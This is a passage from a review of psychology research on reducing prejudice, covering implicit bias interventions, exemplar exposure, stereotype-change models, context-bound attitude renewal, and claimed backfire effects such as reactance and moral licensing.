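A short-lived drop in bias might still be useful if it improved behaviour while it lasted, for instance during a job interview. The meta-analysis by Forscher and colleagues, the broadest test of this idea, combined 492 studies with 87,418 participants, on topics from racial bias to addiction. Because the studies compared many different treatments, the researchers used a network meta-analysis, which can estimate how treatment A compares with C from studies that compared A with B and B with C.

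Procedures that tried to weaken an association lowered scores on implicit measures by about 0.23 standard deviations compared with a neutral task. Those that gave people a goal, such as responding without bias, lowered them by 0.29. These effects are modest and probably overestimated, because the data contained fewer non-significant results than they should have.

Only about one sample in six included a measure of behaviour, such as how close someone chose to sit to a Black person. Procedures that directly targeted associations changed behaviour by 0.10 standard deviations, which the researchers call trivial. Procedures that made people feel threatened showed the opposite pattern: they hardly affected implicit measures (0.05) but had a fair-sized effect on behaviour (0.39), though that estimate comes from only six procedures.

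The researchers then tested for *mediation*, or whether a treatment changes behaviour through the implicit measure. For each study, they in effect multiplied the treatment's effect on the implicit measure by the measure's link with behaviour. In 63 samples with the necessary data, they found no sign that this product, the indirect effect, differed from zero.

A null result was likely from the start. The average correlation between implicit measures and behaviour in these experiments was .09, and an effect of 0.23 standard deviations corresponds to a correlation of about .11. Multiplying these correlations gives an indirect effect of about .01, which is very hard to distinguish from zero with 63 samples. Forscher and colleagues give other possible reasons, including unreliable measures and behaviours that nobody should have expected to change. The analysis therefore can't rule out that associations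 cause behaviour, but it does suggest that shifting IAT scores by the usual amount is a poor way to change behaviour.

All these studies concerned associations that people already had. New attitudes toward something unfamiliar might last longer than changes to existing associations. Forscher and colleagues describe an experiment, not included in their analysis, in which participants learned about invented policy proposals that the researchers randomly attributed to Democrats or Republicans. Five days later, the party label still affected participants' stated opinions, and their implicit attitudes still statistically accounted for that effect.

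Prejudice itself may be easier to change than scores on implicit measures. *Prejudice Reduction* (Paluck, Porat and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 418 randomised experiments from 2007 to 2019, and two-thirds of the outcomes were ordinary survey answers. On average, prejudice fell by d = 0.36. On a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), that would raise someone's feelings towards Black people from 40 to about 48.

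Effects were much larger in smaller studies. Experiments that treated 25 people or fewer had an average effect of 0.61, while those that treated 78 or more averaged 0.19, or about four points on the same scale. When the reviewers extended this trend to a study of unlimited size, the expected effect was close to zero. That extrapolation is uncertain, but publication bias would produce this pattern.

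The reviewers classed 76% of the experiments as light-touch, meaning cheap, easy to run and under ten minutes long. They consider the long-term effects of these treatments unclear. Only 7% of outcomes were behavioural, and no year had more than four field experiments. In some of those, people treated another group better while their attitudes towards it stayed the same. If that holds up, attitude tests can miss useful changes in behaviour, as well as detect attitude changes that don't affect behaviour.

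### Longer training

If five minutes is too short, an hour of training followed by weeks of practice might do better. In *Long-term reduction in implicit race bias*, Devine, Forscher and colleagues (2012) treated bias as a habit that people can break if they notice it, care about it and have something to do instead. They randomly assigned 53 students to the training and 38 to a control group, and told everyone their IAT score. The trained students also learned how implicit bias can lead to discrimination and were taught techniques to use in everyday life. One was to think of people who defy the stereotype. Others included replacing stereotyped thoughts, learning about people as individuals, imagining their point of view and seeking more contact with them.

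The trained students' IAT scores fell and were still lower eight weeks later, while the control group's scores did not fall. This effect lasted far longer than any in the 2016 studies. But with groups of 53 and 38, a simple comparison at one point in time reaches significance only if the effect size (d) is about 0.4 or more.

Some of the same researchers then repeated the experiment with 292 students in *Breaking the prejudice habit* (Forscher, Mitamura and colleagues, 2017). They sent out tests every other day for two weeks, and this time implicit bias fell in untrained students as well as trained ones. Repeated practice with the IAT may explain this, since students completed nearly five of the seven follow-ups on average.

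The training did make students more concerned about discrimination, and this lasted the full two weeks. It also made them more aware of their own bias, although this effect shrank in the second week. Two years later, in what looked like an unrelated study, trained students were more likely than the others to object on a public online forum to an essay that endorsed racial stereotyping. This is a rare case of changed behaviour after a long delay. However, only a subsample took part, and the researchers tested three behaviours, which made it more likely that at least one would differ by chance. The researchers now argue that changes in what people know and believe matter more for long-term behaviour than changes in implicit bias.

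*Why Antibias Interventions (Need Not) Fail* (Schmader, Dennehy and Baron, 2022) describes a less encouraging field trial, in which employees at a large company watched an hour-long video about gender bias, bias in general, or an unrelated topic. Those who learned about bias were more willing to acknowledge it and said they intended to support inclusion. But when the company later gave employees the chance to mentor new colleagues or nominate someone for recognition, those who had learned about bias did no more for women than the control group.

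### Living with the exemplars

Outside the laboratory, people can be exposed to exemplars for months or years, through teachers, roommates, leaders or long-running broadcasts. Lai and colleagues regard prolonged everyday experience, such as taking a semester-long course on prejudice or sharing a college room with someone of another race, as one of the more promising routes to lasting change. But most studies of such experiences measured people while the experience was still going on. They show that a change can last as long as its cause, as the environmental theory would predict, but did not test whether it continues afterwards. One exception is a study of a six-month programme on the music and culture of Cape Verde, in which sixth-graders who took part still showed less bias against dark skin up to two years after the programme ended.

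Dasgupta, who co-wrote the 2001 experiment, later worked with Shaki Asgari on *Seeing Is Believing* (2004), which followed women at a women's college and a coeducational one for a year. The students at the women's college came to hold weaker automatic stereotypes about women, and contact with female professors statistically accounted for the difference between the colleges. But the students had chosen their colleges, so the two groups may have differed in ways that affected how their views developed. Those at the women's college were also still surrounded by female professors when they took the final test.

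A policy in India came closer to a true experiment. A 1993 constitutional amendment reserved a third of village council leaderships for women, and in West Bengal the villages that had to elect a woman were chosen at random. *Powerful Women* (Beaman et al., 2009) studied villages with and without this quota. Compared with other men, those who had lived under a woman leader rated women as more effective leaders and associated them less strongly with domestic roles, but they still preferred male leaders in general. More women later stood for and won council seats in villages where the quota had applied at the previous two elections.

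This is far more exposure than a quiz provides, since the exemplar governs the village for years and everyone sees the results. Besides serving as examples, women leaders made decisions about public services, and the quotas may have given other women political contacts and practical encouragement, so changed attitudes are only one possible reason more women later ran for office.

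## Why can a stereotype survive its counterexamples?

Men in West Bengal still preferred male leaders in general after years under a woman leader. Stereotypes often survive contrary evidence like this, and psychologists have three main models of how people handle it.

In the *bookkeeping* model, each contrary fact weakens the stereotype a little, but the stereotype can survive because a few new facts don't outweigh years of earlier ones. In the *conversion* model, ordinary counterexamples barely change the stereotype, but a dramatic one can overturn it. In the *subtyping* model, described earlier, people keep the stereotype by treating counterexamples as exceptions.

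### The same facts, spread out or concentrated

All three models allow a stereotype to survive, so Weber and Crocker (1983), in *Cognitive processes in the revision of stereotypic beliefs*, tested a case where the models' predictions differ. They gave people descriptions of members of a group, such as lawyers, and varied how the facts that contradicted the stereotype were distributed among the members. Some participants read about many members who each defied the stereotype a little, while others read about a few who defied it completely. The first experiment also varied whether participants read about a small or large sample of the group.

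Suppose you read about 30 lawyers and learn whether each one is hard-working or lazy, neat or messy, and outgoing or shy. The stereotype is that lawyers are hard-working, neat and outgoing, and 30 of these 90 facts contradict it. In the spread-out version, every lawyer has one trait that contradicts the stereotype, so ten are lazy, ten are messy and ten are shy. In the concentrated version, ten lawyers are lazy, messy and shy, and the other 20 fit the stereotype. You then estimate how many of the next 100 lawyers will be hard-working.

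| Model | Contrary facts spread over all 30 | Contrary facts concentrated in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping | 67 | 67 |
| Conversion | Close to 100 | Well below 67 |
| Subtyping | 67 | Close to 100 |

The figure of 67 comes from the 30 lawyers alone. Earlier experience of hard-working lawyers would raise it.

Weber and Crocker found that stereotypes stayed stronger when the contrary facts were concentrated in a few group members, as subtyping predicts. When the facts were spread across many members, the results fit bookkeeping better. Another of their experiments suggested that stereotypes survived concentrated evidence because people saw the dramatic misfits as unrepresentative of the group. Johnston and Hewstone (1992), in *Cognitive models of stereotype change*, also found the most change when contrary facts were spread out. They tested several explanations, and only one, how typical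 the misfits seemed, could statistically account for the difference.

The facts that contradict the stereotype of lawyers are mostly unflattering, so these experiments mainly show how a favourable stereotype survives. An admired member of a disliked group is the opposite case, and people may have other motives for treating that person as an exception.

### Is subtyping a bias?

Subtyping looks like a way of protecting a belief from the evidence. Spicer and Sanborn (2017), in *A Rational Approach to Stereotype Change*, argue that it could instead be a by-product of ordinary categorisation. In their model, people sort individuals into clusters by similarity and estimate how common a trait is within each cluster. With a weak initial assumption that lawyers are as likely to be lazy as hard-working, the estimate for a cluster is:

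(hard-working members + 1) ÷ (all members + 2)

In the spread-out version of the example, all 30 lawyers form one cluster, and the estimate is 21 ÷ 32, or 65.6%. The concentrated version has two clusters, with estimates of 21 ÷ 22, or 95.5%, for the 20 conforming lawyers and 1 ÷ 12, or 8.3%, for the ten misfits. The average, weighted by cluster size, is 66.4%. The stereotype comes out slightly stronger even though the reader has used every fact, because the initial assumption counts for more in the smaller cluster and pulls its estimate further toward 50%.

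The difference is less than one percentage point, and with ten times as many lawyers it would shrink to about a tenth of a point. A reader who considered only the larger cluster would answer 95.5%. We can therefore tell the two kinds of subtyping apart by showing people more evidence. The advantage of spreading the evidence out should fade if people weigh all of it, but if they ignore the misfits, the advantage should persist until the misfits become the larger cluster.

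Spicer and Sanborn had 116 students read about 90 lawyers. Two-thirds of the lawyers' traits contradicted the stereotype. At five points, the students estimated how many lawyers in 100 would have each of 16 traits. Their estimates became less stereotypical as they read, but never by as much as the evidence warranted. Students who saw the contrary traits concentrated in 60 lawyers gave lower estimates for those traits than students who saw them spread across more lawyers. The arrangement made no reliable difference to estimates for the stereotypical traits.

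The gap in the contrary traits narrowed towards the end, as the theory of ordinary categorisation predicts, but the narrowing was not quite statistically significant (p = .062). The model comparison supports the theory even less. The categorisation model fitted the answers only slightly better than the plain bookkeeping model did, and its best-fitting version put every lawyer in a separate cluster. That version gives the same estimates for both arrangements, so it doesn't reproduce the subtyping effect it was meant to explain. Subtyping could still be a reasonable way of sorting people, but this experiment is weak evidence that it is.

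### Finding grounds for an exception

Kunda and Oleson (1995), in *Maintaining Stereotypes in the Face of Disconfirmation*, give a reason to suspect that people keep stereotypes through motivated reasoning. Their participants read about someone who contradicted a stereotype, such as an introverted lawyer. Participants who learned nothing else about the person changed their view of the group, but those who also learned a neutral detail, such as the size of the lawyer's firm, did not.

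The detail had no obvious connection to the stereotype beforehand. But after reading about the lawyer who didn't fit the stereotype, participants came to see the detail as unusual for lawyers and as a sign of being different. They seem to have used whatever was available to explain why this lawyer was an exception.

A neutral detail did not have this effect when the person was an extreme example of the stereotype, such as an unusually extroverted lawyer. If people sorted individuals purely by similarity, they might set that lawyer aside as readily as an introverted one. Kunda and Oleson conclude that people look for an excuse when someone strongly challenges their beliefs. But people may instead be trying to explain someone who puzzles them, and an extreme example of the stereotype is not puzzling.

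Whichever reading is right, the result is a problem for anyone who hopes to change minds with real people as examples. An experiment can describe only a person's job and personality, but a real person always has other characteristics, and people might use any of them as a reason to treat that person as an exception.

Making a counterexample more striking may not help. In *When Exceptions Prove the Rule* (1997), Kunda and Oleson found that moderate counterexamples changed stereotypes more than extreme ones, the reverse of what conversion predicts. In *How subtyping shapes perception* (2008), Deutsch and Fazio give the example that people would be more likely to set aside an extremely introverted lawyer as an exception than a moderately introverted one.

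In *Social Group Discovery, Structure, and Stereotype Updating*, Martinez, Krasner and colleagues (2025) tested how much someone must differ from a group to be seen as separate from it. In their first experiment, 284 participants learned the opinions of eight people on eight political issues. Seven of the eight nearly always agreed with one another, and the eighth disagreed with them on 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the issues, depending on the condition. Participants then rated how similar each pair of people was, and the researchers used the ratings to estimate how many groups each participant saw.

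When the eighth person disagreed on a quarter of the issues, participants rated that person as less similar to the others, but the average number of groups was only 1.66, hardly more than with no disagreement. Martinez and colleagues call this *subgrouping*, treating someone as a different kind of group member who still belongs. The average rose to 1.87 when the person disagreed on half the issues and to 2.40 when the person disagreed on all of them. At that level of disagreement, many participants put the dissenter outside the group.

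Their theory predicts that a moderate dissenter should change beliefs about the group most, because an extreme one no longer counts as a member. To test this, the researchers asked participants to guess a newcomer's opinion and say how confident they were. Confidence should have dropped with moderate dissent and recovered once the dissenter was clearly an outsider. Confidence followed that pattern in only two of the seven experiments, both of which included the participant in the group. A different measure, how similar the other members seemed to one another, fitted the prediction more often, but the researchers chose it after seeing the results. The experiments therefore show fairly clearly when people separate a misfit from a group, but provide much weaker evidence about how this affects the stereotype.

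These studies suggest that people may dismiss a famous exemplar as an exception, because a celebrity is usually an extreme case with many details that could justify doing so. However, Kurdi and colleagues found no improvement when they replaced the celebrities in the racial-bias quiz with strangers.

### Liked celebrities and sympathy for the group

A counterexample might affect how people feel about a group without changing what they think its members are like. *Effects of atypical exemplars on racial beliefs* (1995) examined this possibility in three experiments with a total of 282 undergraduates. The experiments tested how images of highly successful Black Americans affect White people's beliefs about the position of Black Americans in general.

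Bodenhausen, Schwarz and colleagues found that students saw more discrimination in American society after thinking about a successful and well-liked Black celebrity. Successful figures they felt neutral about had no such effect. The increase contradicted a worry at the time, known as "enlightened racism", that success stories would convince White audiences that racism no longer held anyone back.

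The researchers propose that warm feelings towards the celebrity briefly improve feelings towards the group. People then use those feelings as a shortcut when they judge, for example, how much discrimination the group faces. They don't have to conclude that Black Americans are generally like the celebrity, so this could work even if the celebrity is very unusual.

The effect vanished when students first thought about how atypical the celebrities were. In the experiments on the racial-bias quiz, pointing out the exemplars' race made them more effective. The two results are compatible. An audience may need to connect the exemplar with the group, and a reminder that the exemplar is atypical breaks that connection.

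In a follow-up by Bodenhausen and colleagues (2001), *Personalized Versus Generalized Benefits of Stereotype Disconfirmation*, some participants did a task that led them to include an unusual person in the group, and others did one that led them to exclude the person. Inclusion produced less stereotyped judgements of the group but more stereotyped judgements of the individual. The effects were weaker when participants had more reason to think carefully.

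*Enhancing the Impact of Counterstereotypic Information* (1996) reports that a counterexample weakens a stereotype more if the person seems like a typical member of the group, or if people are encouraged to attribute the surprising behaviour to the person's character. Someone who thinks a lawyer was quiet only because of a sore throat has no reason to change their view of lawyers.

### First impressions that return in new settings

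Even when people accept contrary evidence, they may apply it only in the setting where they learned it. In *Contextualized Attitude Change*, Gawronski, Rydell and colleagues give the example of Sally, who likes her new colleague Harry and then sees him being rude at the gym. She may now dislike him at the gym but still like him at work and in places where she has never met him, such as a bookshop.

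Rydell and Gawronski (2009) produced this pattern using only coloured screen backgrounds. Some participants read good things about a man against, say, a yellow background, then bad things about him against a blue one. Others read the bad information first. The researchers then briefly showed the man's picture, followed by a Chinese character, and asked whether the character looked more or less pleasant than average. People tend to prefer a character that follows a face they like, so the ratings measured participants' reactions to the man.

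Participants' reactions matched the newer information only on the second background. Their first impression came back on the first background, and also on a third background in a colour they had never seen with the man. Psychologists call this return *renewal*, a term from animal research, where a fear that has disappeared in one cage can reappear in another.

Gawronski and colleagues think a first impression can survive contradictory information because that information is surprising. People pay little attention to the setting while they form a first impression, so they store that impression as a general fact about the person. When new information contradicts it, surprise makes them look for what has changed, and they store the new information together with the setting. The old impression remains the default everywhere else.

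A memory test supports the first part of this explanation. Participants read 30 statements about a person, shown on backgrounds of different colours. They could later identify the 21st statement's background only at chance level if the statement fitted the others, but did much better if it contradicted them. In another experiment, the first impression and the contrary information appeared on the same background, and the first impression still returned on a new background. People can apparently associate surprising information with its setting even when the setting doesn't explain it.

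With photographs of real places, the new impression carried over to places that looked like the original or were the same kind of place, but not to places that differed in both respects.

### How reliable is the effect?

Some later experiments from the same laboratories failed to find renewal. Gawronski, Hu and colleagues therefore combined all 30 of their studies, 20 of them unpublished, with 3,142 participants in total, in *Generalization Versus Contextualization in Automatic Evaluation Revisited*. Reactions on the first and second backgrounds differed by an average of d = 0.25. Reactions on a new background and the second one differed by an average of d = 0.17 in the 27 studies that measured this. Both differences are reliably above zero but much smaller than those in the early experiments.

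These averages are more trustworthy than most because they include unpublished failures. They also include some conditions designed to weaken the effect, so the usual effect may be a little larger. But a difference of 0.17 means only that contrary information tends to count for somewhat less in a new setting, not that people generally go back to their first impression.

The effects were larger in the United States than in Canada, Europe or Singapore, and were not significant in the Singaporean samples. A later analysis that added a new study and dropped an unreliable measure did find renewal in Asian samples. Another pair of researchers, Klein and Ratliff (2014), also found renewal, even when participants had unlimited time to answer. In the combined analysis, however, the effect was close to zero when the picture task left more time between the face and the character. It is therefore unclear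 whether a moment's thought is enough to overcome the first impression.

### What keeps the first impression from returning

Learning the contrary information in several settings can prevent renewal. When Gawronski and colleagues presented it on many different backgrounds instead of one, reactions to the person were neutral everywhere, a mixture of the good and the bad. Contrary facts seem to have more influence when they are spread over many members of a group, as Weber and Crocker found, or over many settings, perhaps because people then can't as easily dismiss them as peculiar to one person or place.

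People also revise a first impression when they have a reason to reinterpret it. Participants in Mann and Ferguson (2015) read about a man who broke into a house and took precious things from a bedroom. They then learned that he had gone in to save children from a fire, which changed the meaning of the earlier facts without contradicting them. Brannon and Gawronski (2017) found that an impression revised this way held on every background.

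Gawronski and colleagues expected people to tie a single, very revealing act to its setting if it contradicted everything before it, because such an act is surprising. But this impression held in every setting too. They suggest that people may treat an extremely bad act as proof of someone's character, or that the act is so striking that nobody notices the setting. Either explanation has to be added to the original theory.

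This seems to conflict with the finding that extreme counterexamples change stereotypes less. The difference may be whether people are judging a person or a group. One shocking act can be enough for people to decide what a particular man is like, but they learn little from it about other men in his group, and the more extreme the act is, the more easily they can dismiss him as an exception.

The theory also predicts that if people pay attention to the setting while forming their first impression, that impression will be tied to the setting too, and so will be less likely to return in a new one. An early experiment found this, but in the combined data the first impression returned, if anything, more strongly.

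These experiments tested impressions of a single invented person, formed minutes earlier, so they can't show that a lifelong racial stereotype behaves the same way. But they expose a gap in how researchers test for lasting change. A changed attitude might look durable when measured weeks later in the same laboratory, yet be absent everywhere else. Gawronski and colleagues include the 2012 prejudice-habit training among the studies that tested for lasting change in this way, and recommend repeating such tests in a different place as well as later. The same advice would apply to a language model that behaves well only in situations like those in its training, whatever the cause.

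### Two cases from football

In *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq*, Salma Mousa (2020) tested whether change in one real setting carries over to another. She worked with Iraqi Christians whom the Islamic State had driven from their homes, and randomly assigned them to all-Christian football teams or to teams that also had Muslim players.

Christians with Muslim teammates were more likely to vote for a Muslim from another team to receive a sportsmanship award, to sign up for a mixed team the next season, and to be training with Muslims six months after the programme ended. But they were not substantially more likely to visit a restaurant in mostly Muslim Mosul or attend a mixed social event, and their attitudes towards Muslims showed no consistent change.

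Because assignment was random, it is reasonable to attribute the changes to the mixed teams, and some of the results concern behaviour months later. The players' goodwill extended to Muslims they had not played alongside, so they were not simply treating their own teammates as exceptions, but it did not clearly extend to settings outside football.

This looks like context-bound learning, but Mousa's study can't establish that. Players may have thought of Muslim footballers as a special kind of Muslim, which would be subtyping on a larger scale. A displaced Christian might also avoid Mosul because he fears the city, whatever he thinks of its people. Teammates are also more than exemplars, because they have to cooperate and they win or lose together.

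Mohamed Salah, an Egyptian forward who joined Liverpool in 2017, is closer to the admired figures in the laboratory studies, since most fans know him only from a distance. He is visibly Muslim and prostrates himself in prayer after scoring. *Can Exposure to Celebrities Reduce Prejudice?* (Alrababa'h, Marble et al., 2021) studied what happened after he arrived.

The researchers could not randomly assign Salah to a city, so they compared the Liverpool area with a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of other areas chosen to match its earlier record of hate crime. After Salah joined the club, hate crime in the Liverpool area was 16% lower than in the synthetic control. The researchers also analysed 15 million tweets by British football fans and found that Liverpool fans' rate of posting anti-Muslim tweets fell by half relative to that of fans of other leading clubs.

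These are large changes in behaviour outside the laboratory, and they followed exposure to someone extremely atypical. This fits Bodenhausen and colleagues' account, in which liking a celebrity improves feelings towards the group, better than the idea that people must see the celebrity as a typical member. A survey experiment by the researchers who studied these changes suggested that drawing attention to Salah's religion helped fans extend their good feelings to Muslims in general.

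The case for Salah's influence still depends on the comparison areas showing what would have happened without him. A change in local policing could also have widened the gap, as could a different local reaction to the Manchester Arena bombing a month before he signed. We can't tell from the crime figures whether the people who stopped offending followed football. The tweets do come from fans, but a fan might stop posting insults because other supporters would object, without any change in private opinion. Salah was scoring goals for Liverpool throughout the period, so the study can't show whether the goodwill would outlast a bad season or his departure.

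## Can good examples backfire?

Exemplars and messages of tolerance often have little effect, or an effect that soon disappears. Some researchers go further and claim that good examples can backfire, leaving people more prejudiced or less helpful than if nobody had intervened. They have used this idea to describe at least five effects, which have different causes and need different evidence.

A rebound, unlike fading, takes people past their starting point. Suppose a group's average bias score falls from 50 to 40 after a film, then rises to 55 over the next week. This could be a rebound only if similar people who never saw the film are still at about 50. If they have also risen to 55, something else probably caused the increase, such as the week's news. The comparison group matters for the other effects too, since a clumsy message can do worse than a skilful one and still do better than no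 message.

| Claimed effect | Supposed cause | Who the comparison group should be |
|---|---|---|
| Rebound after suppression | Pushing a thought away makes it come back more easily | People who did not suppress the thought |
| Reactance | People resent pressure and resist it | People who received no message |
| Moral licensing | A good deed makes a later bad one feel acceptable | People who first did something neutral |
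| Discouragement | The role model's success looks out of reach | People who saw no role model |
| Misreading | Viewers side with the character the writers meant to mock | People whom chance kept from seeing the programme |

### Trying not to think of something

Someone who has just seen an admirable member of a disliked group may try to suppress stereotyped thoughts. *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression* (Wegner, Schneider and colleagues, 1987) suggests this could backfire. Participants spoke their thoughts aloud for five minutes while trying not to think of a white bear, and were asked to ring a bell whenever they failed. They rang it repeatedly, and when they were then told to think about the bear for five minutes, they mentioned it more than people who had been told to think about it from the start.

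Wegner's later theory explains this with two mental processes, one that searches for distractions and takes effort, and another that monitors for the unwanted thought and takes almost no effort. The monitoring keeps the thought easy to recall, so it returns once the effort stops. A second explanation is that the distractions become reminders. Someone who stared at a computer to avoid thinking of the bear may later think of the bear when they see the computer.

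Macrae, Bodenhausen and colleagues (1994), in *Out of mind but back in sight*, applied the idea to stereotypes. Participants saw a photograph of a skinhead and wrote about a typical day in his life. The researchers told half of them to avoid stereotypes, and that half wrote less stereotyped passages. But when everyone wrote about a second skinhead without that instruction, the same half wrote more stereotyped passages than the others. In another experiment, people who had suppressed the stereotype later sat further from the seat they believed a skinhead was using.

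The evidence has weakened since then. Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2020), in *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression*, combined 41 comparisons involving 1,636 people and found a small rebound of d = 0.19, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.35. When they corrected for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, they could no longer distinguish the rebound from zero, though they note that such corrections are unreliable when results vary this much. Niczyporuk (2025), in *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts*, adds that 46% of those comparisons went in the opposite direction.

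The usual comparison group is a further problem. In many of these experiments, one group first suppresses a thought while the other concentrates on it, and then both groups concentrate on it. By the second period, the comparison group has already spent several minutes thinking about white bears and may have run out of ideas. Some of the apparent rebound could therefore be due to the comparison group's boredom.

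It is also unclear what people do when an experimenter tells them not to think of something. *Reconsidering thought suppression and ironic processing* (2024) lists several possibilities, including blocking out all thoughts, picturing a pink elephant instead, and daydreaming about dinner. Some people may also resent the instruction. In *Taming the white bear* (2023), researchers told 171 students not to think of a white bear, but gave some of them permission to think of it if they needed to. Suppression was easier for those with permission, which suggests that resentment causes some of the difficulty.

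In a different kind of experiment, participants learn pairs of words, then see the first word of some pairs and try to keep the second out of mind. They later remember those second words worse than words from pairs they had learned but neither practised nor suppressed. Niczyporuk reports that this result replicates well, so suppressing a thought does not generally make it stronger.

Suppression does seem to fail when people are busy. In studies where participants also had a second task, such as memorising a string of numbers, Wang and colleagues found that people trying to suppress a thought had it more often than people trying to have it (d = 0.34). This effect was measured during suppression, so it doesn't show whether the thought rebounds later.

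### Resenting the pressure

*Reactance* is the urge to resist when someone seems to be taking away a choice. Legault, Gutsell and Inzlicht (2011), in *Ironic Effects of Antiprejudice Messages*, tested whether reactance could make a campaign against prejudice increase it. They gave 103 non-Black students in Toronto one of three texts. One brochure urged readers to combat prejudice and comply with social norms. Another stressed that the choice was theirs and explained why reducing prejudice was worthwhile. The third text only defined prejudice.

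Students who read the pressuring brochure expressed more prejudice against Black people than the third group, and students who read the brochure about choice expressed less. The researchers repeated the test on 109 students with a subtler method. Students agreed or disagreed with statements about either social pressure ("I should avoid being a racist") or personal values ("I value diversity"), and wrote three sentences on the same theme. The average prejudice score on the questionnaire was 4.43 after the statements about pressure, 4.04 after neutral questions and 3.71 after the statements about values. IAT scores showed the same pattern.

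This is a true test of backfire because it includes people who received no message. The questionnaire difference between the pressured and neutral groups works out to about d = 0.7. But each group had only about 36 students, so the rough 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.2 to 1.2. The other two tests of backfire, the brochure experiment and the IAT, only just reached statistical significance.

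The explanation is also less certain than the result, because Legault and colleagues attribute the increase to defiance but did not measure it. They did measure how much students wanted to avoid prejudice for their own reasons, and the average was almost the same for students who read the pressuring brochure (−2.54) as for students with no brochure (−2.57).

A much larger experiment on another subject gives some idea of how general the effect is. In *A global experiment on motivating social distancing during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022), the Psychological Science Accelerator, a network of laboratories, gave 25,718 people in 89 countries a shaming message, a message that stressed choice, or no message. The shaming message made people feel more driven by guilt and fear of disapproval. It also left them more defiant than the message about choice did, but no more so than people who got no message.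 Comparing only the two messages would have made the shaming message look as if it had backfired. Neither message changed what people intended to do.

Good examples don't always backfire, even among people one might expect to resist them. *I won’t listen if I think we’re losing our way* (2023) tested messages against anti-Muslim prejudice and found little overall effect. Participants low in right-wing authoritarianism, a tendency to defer to established authority and convention, became less prejudiced after someone from their own group spoke out. Those high in it became neither more nor less prejudiced.

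Brauer, Er-rafiy and colleagues (2012), in *Describing a group in positive terms reduces prejudice less effectively*, found that describing a group with both good and bad traits reduced prejudice more than describing it with only good ones. This is a reason to avoid flawless exemplars, but it doesn't show that they backfire, because the wholly positive description still reduced prejudice somewhat.

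### Taking a good deed as permission

*Moral licensing* means behaving worse after behaving well. Psychologists describe two versions. In one, people treat their good deeds as making up for something they know is wrong. In the other, a good deed works as a credential. Someone who has shown they aren't sexist may feel safe saying that a job suits a man, because the remark no longer looks like sexism.

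Benoît Monin and Dale Miller tested the second version in 2001. In their first study, participants judged sexist statements about either "most women" or "some women". People reject more of the "most women" statements, and rejecting them was supposed to make participants feel they had proved they weren't sexist. Participants then read about a job negotiating contracts with builders. Men who had judged the "most women" statements favoured a man for the job more strongly than men who had judged the "some women" statements, a large effect (d = 0.87). Among women, the effect was only 0.10. A later replication at many universities found an effect of 0.14, similar for men and women.

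In the second study, participants chose among five applicants for a consulting job. One was clearly the best, and the researchers varied whether that person was a White man, a White woman or a Black man. Participants who could hire an outstanding woman or Black man later expressed stronger preferences for a man for a job in the building trade or a White officer for a post in a hostile police department.

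Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Licensing via Credentials*, repeated this experiment with 932 Americans. For the police job, an earlier chance to hire a Black man made almost no difference (d = 0.04). For the building job, the effect was reversed. On a scale from −3 (much better for women) to 3 (much better for men), participants who had been able to hire the outstanding woman averaged 0.73, compared with 1.10 for those who had seen only male applicants (d = −0.39). They acted more consistently with their earlier choice than licensing predicts. A reviewer also objected that choosing the best candidate need not prove anything about a person's attitude to women or Black people.

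The wider evidence for moral licensing is also weak. The first meta-analysis put the average effect at d = 0.31. Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, corrected for unpublished results and got 0.18 with one method and −0.05 with another.

Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, chose published studies at random to avoid favouring famous or suspicious ones, then reran them online with two and a half times as many participants. Licensing had appeared in 73% of the original findings but appeared in two of the 25 new ones, one of which was marginally significant. Five showed the opposite effect, with good behaviour leading to more good behaviour, and 18 showed no clear effect. If the true effects were as small as the new estimates, the typical original study had about an 11% chance of detecting one.

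These failures may have an explanation that saves part of the theory. Perhaps people need to convince only others, not themselves, that they are good. Licensing should then appear when someone is watching and disappear in anonymous online studies. In *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025) sorted experiments by how closely others observed the participants. After correction for publication bias, the effect was about 0.51 under direct observation and close to zero without it.

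This fits the reputation account, but the estimate for observed behaviour comes from 11 comparisons with 546 people, and its interval runs from 0 to 0.79. The experiments with an observer may also differ from those without one in other ways, since observation wasn't randomly assigned across experiments. Xiao and colleagues also tested whether credentials matter more to people who care about their reputation, and found no evidence that they do. But that test was about personality, and all their participants answered online. A large experiment that randomly assigns people to be watched or left alone would test the reputation account better than another meta-analysis.

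Licensing may also depend on the kind of behaviour. Ferguson and colleagues (2024), in *Influences of past moral behavior*, found reliable licensing only in studies that measured a later bad act, with an average effect of 0.25. In studies where people agreed to a small helpful request and then received a larger one, agreeing to the first made them more likely to agree to the second. *Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior* (2016) suggests that people stay consistent when they connect a good deed with their values, and are more likely to license themselves when they think concretely about what they have accomplished.

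The choice of comparison group can also create an apparent licence. Some researchers ask one group to recall a good deed and the other a bad one. The second group may then behave unusually well to make up for the bad deed, so the first looks worse even if its behaviour hasn't changed.

Even if the licensing effect were reliable, it would apply only loosely to exemplars, because someone who watches an admirable stranger has not done anything good. The closest case is a study by Daniel Effron and colleagues, in which people who had the chance to endorse Barack Obama for president afterwards favoured a White job applicant. Xiao and colleagues describe a later study that looked for a similar effect in Democrats who endorsed a female candidate and did not find one.

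### When a role model's success looks out of reach

An exemplar can change what people think of themselves as well as what they think of a group. Penelope Lockwood and Ziva Kunda argued in *Superstars and Me* (1997) that a star inspires people in the same field who believe they could match the achievement, but may discourage those who think they can't. They had accounting students read about an outstanding final-year student in the same course. First-year students then rated themselves more highly than first-years who had read nothing. Final-year students, who had little time left to catch up, did not rate themselves more highly. The experiments gave much clearer evidence that a star can fail to inspire people than that a star does harm.

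In *My Fair Physicist?* (Diana Betz and Denise Sekaquaptewa, 2012), middle-school girls read about successful female university students, some of whom were conspicuously feminine, with make-up and pink clothes. When the students excelled in science, technology, engineering or maths, girls who read about the feminine ones reported less interest in maths and lower expectations of success than girls who read about the others. Femininity had no such effect when the role models were good at university work in general. In a second study, girls who did not identify with science and maths thought it especially unlikely that they could be both feminine and successful in those fields.

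This study compared two kinds of role model and found that feminine role models motivated girls less than the other kind. People often cite it as proof that feminine role models put girls off science, but it can't show whether either kind was worse than no role model at all.

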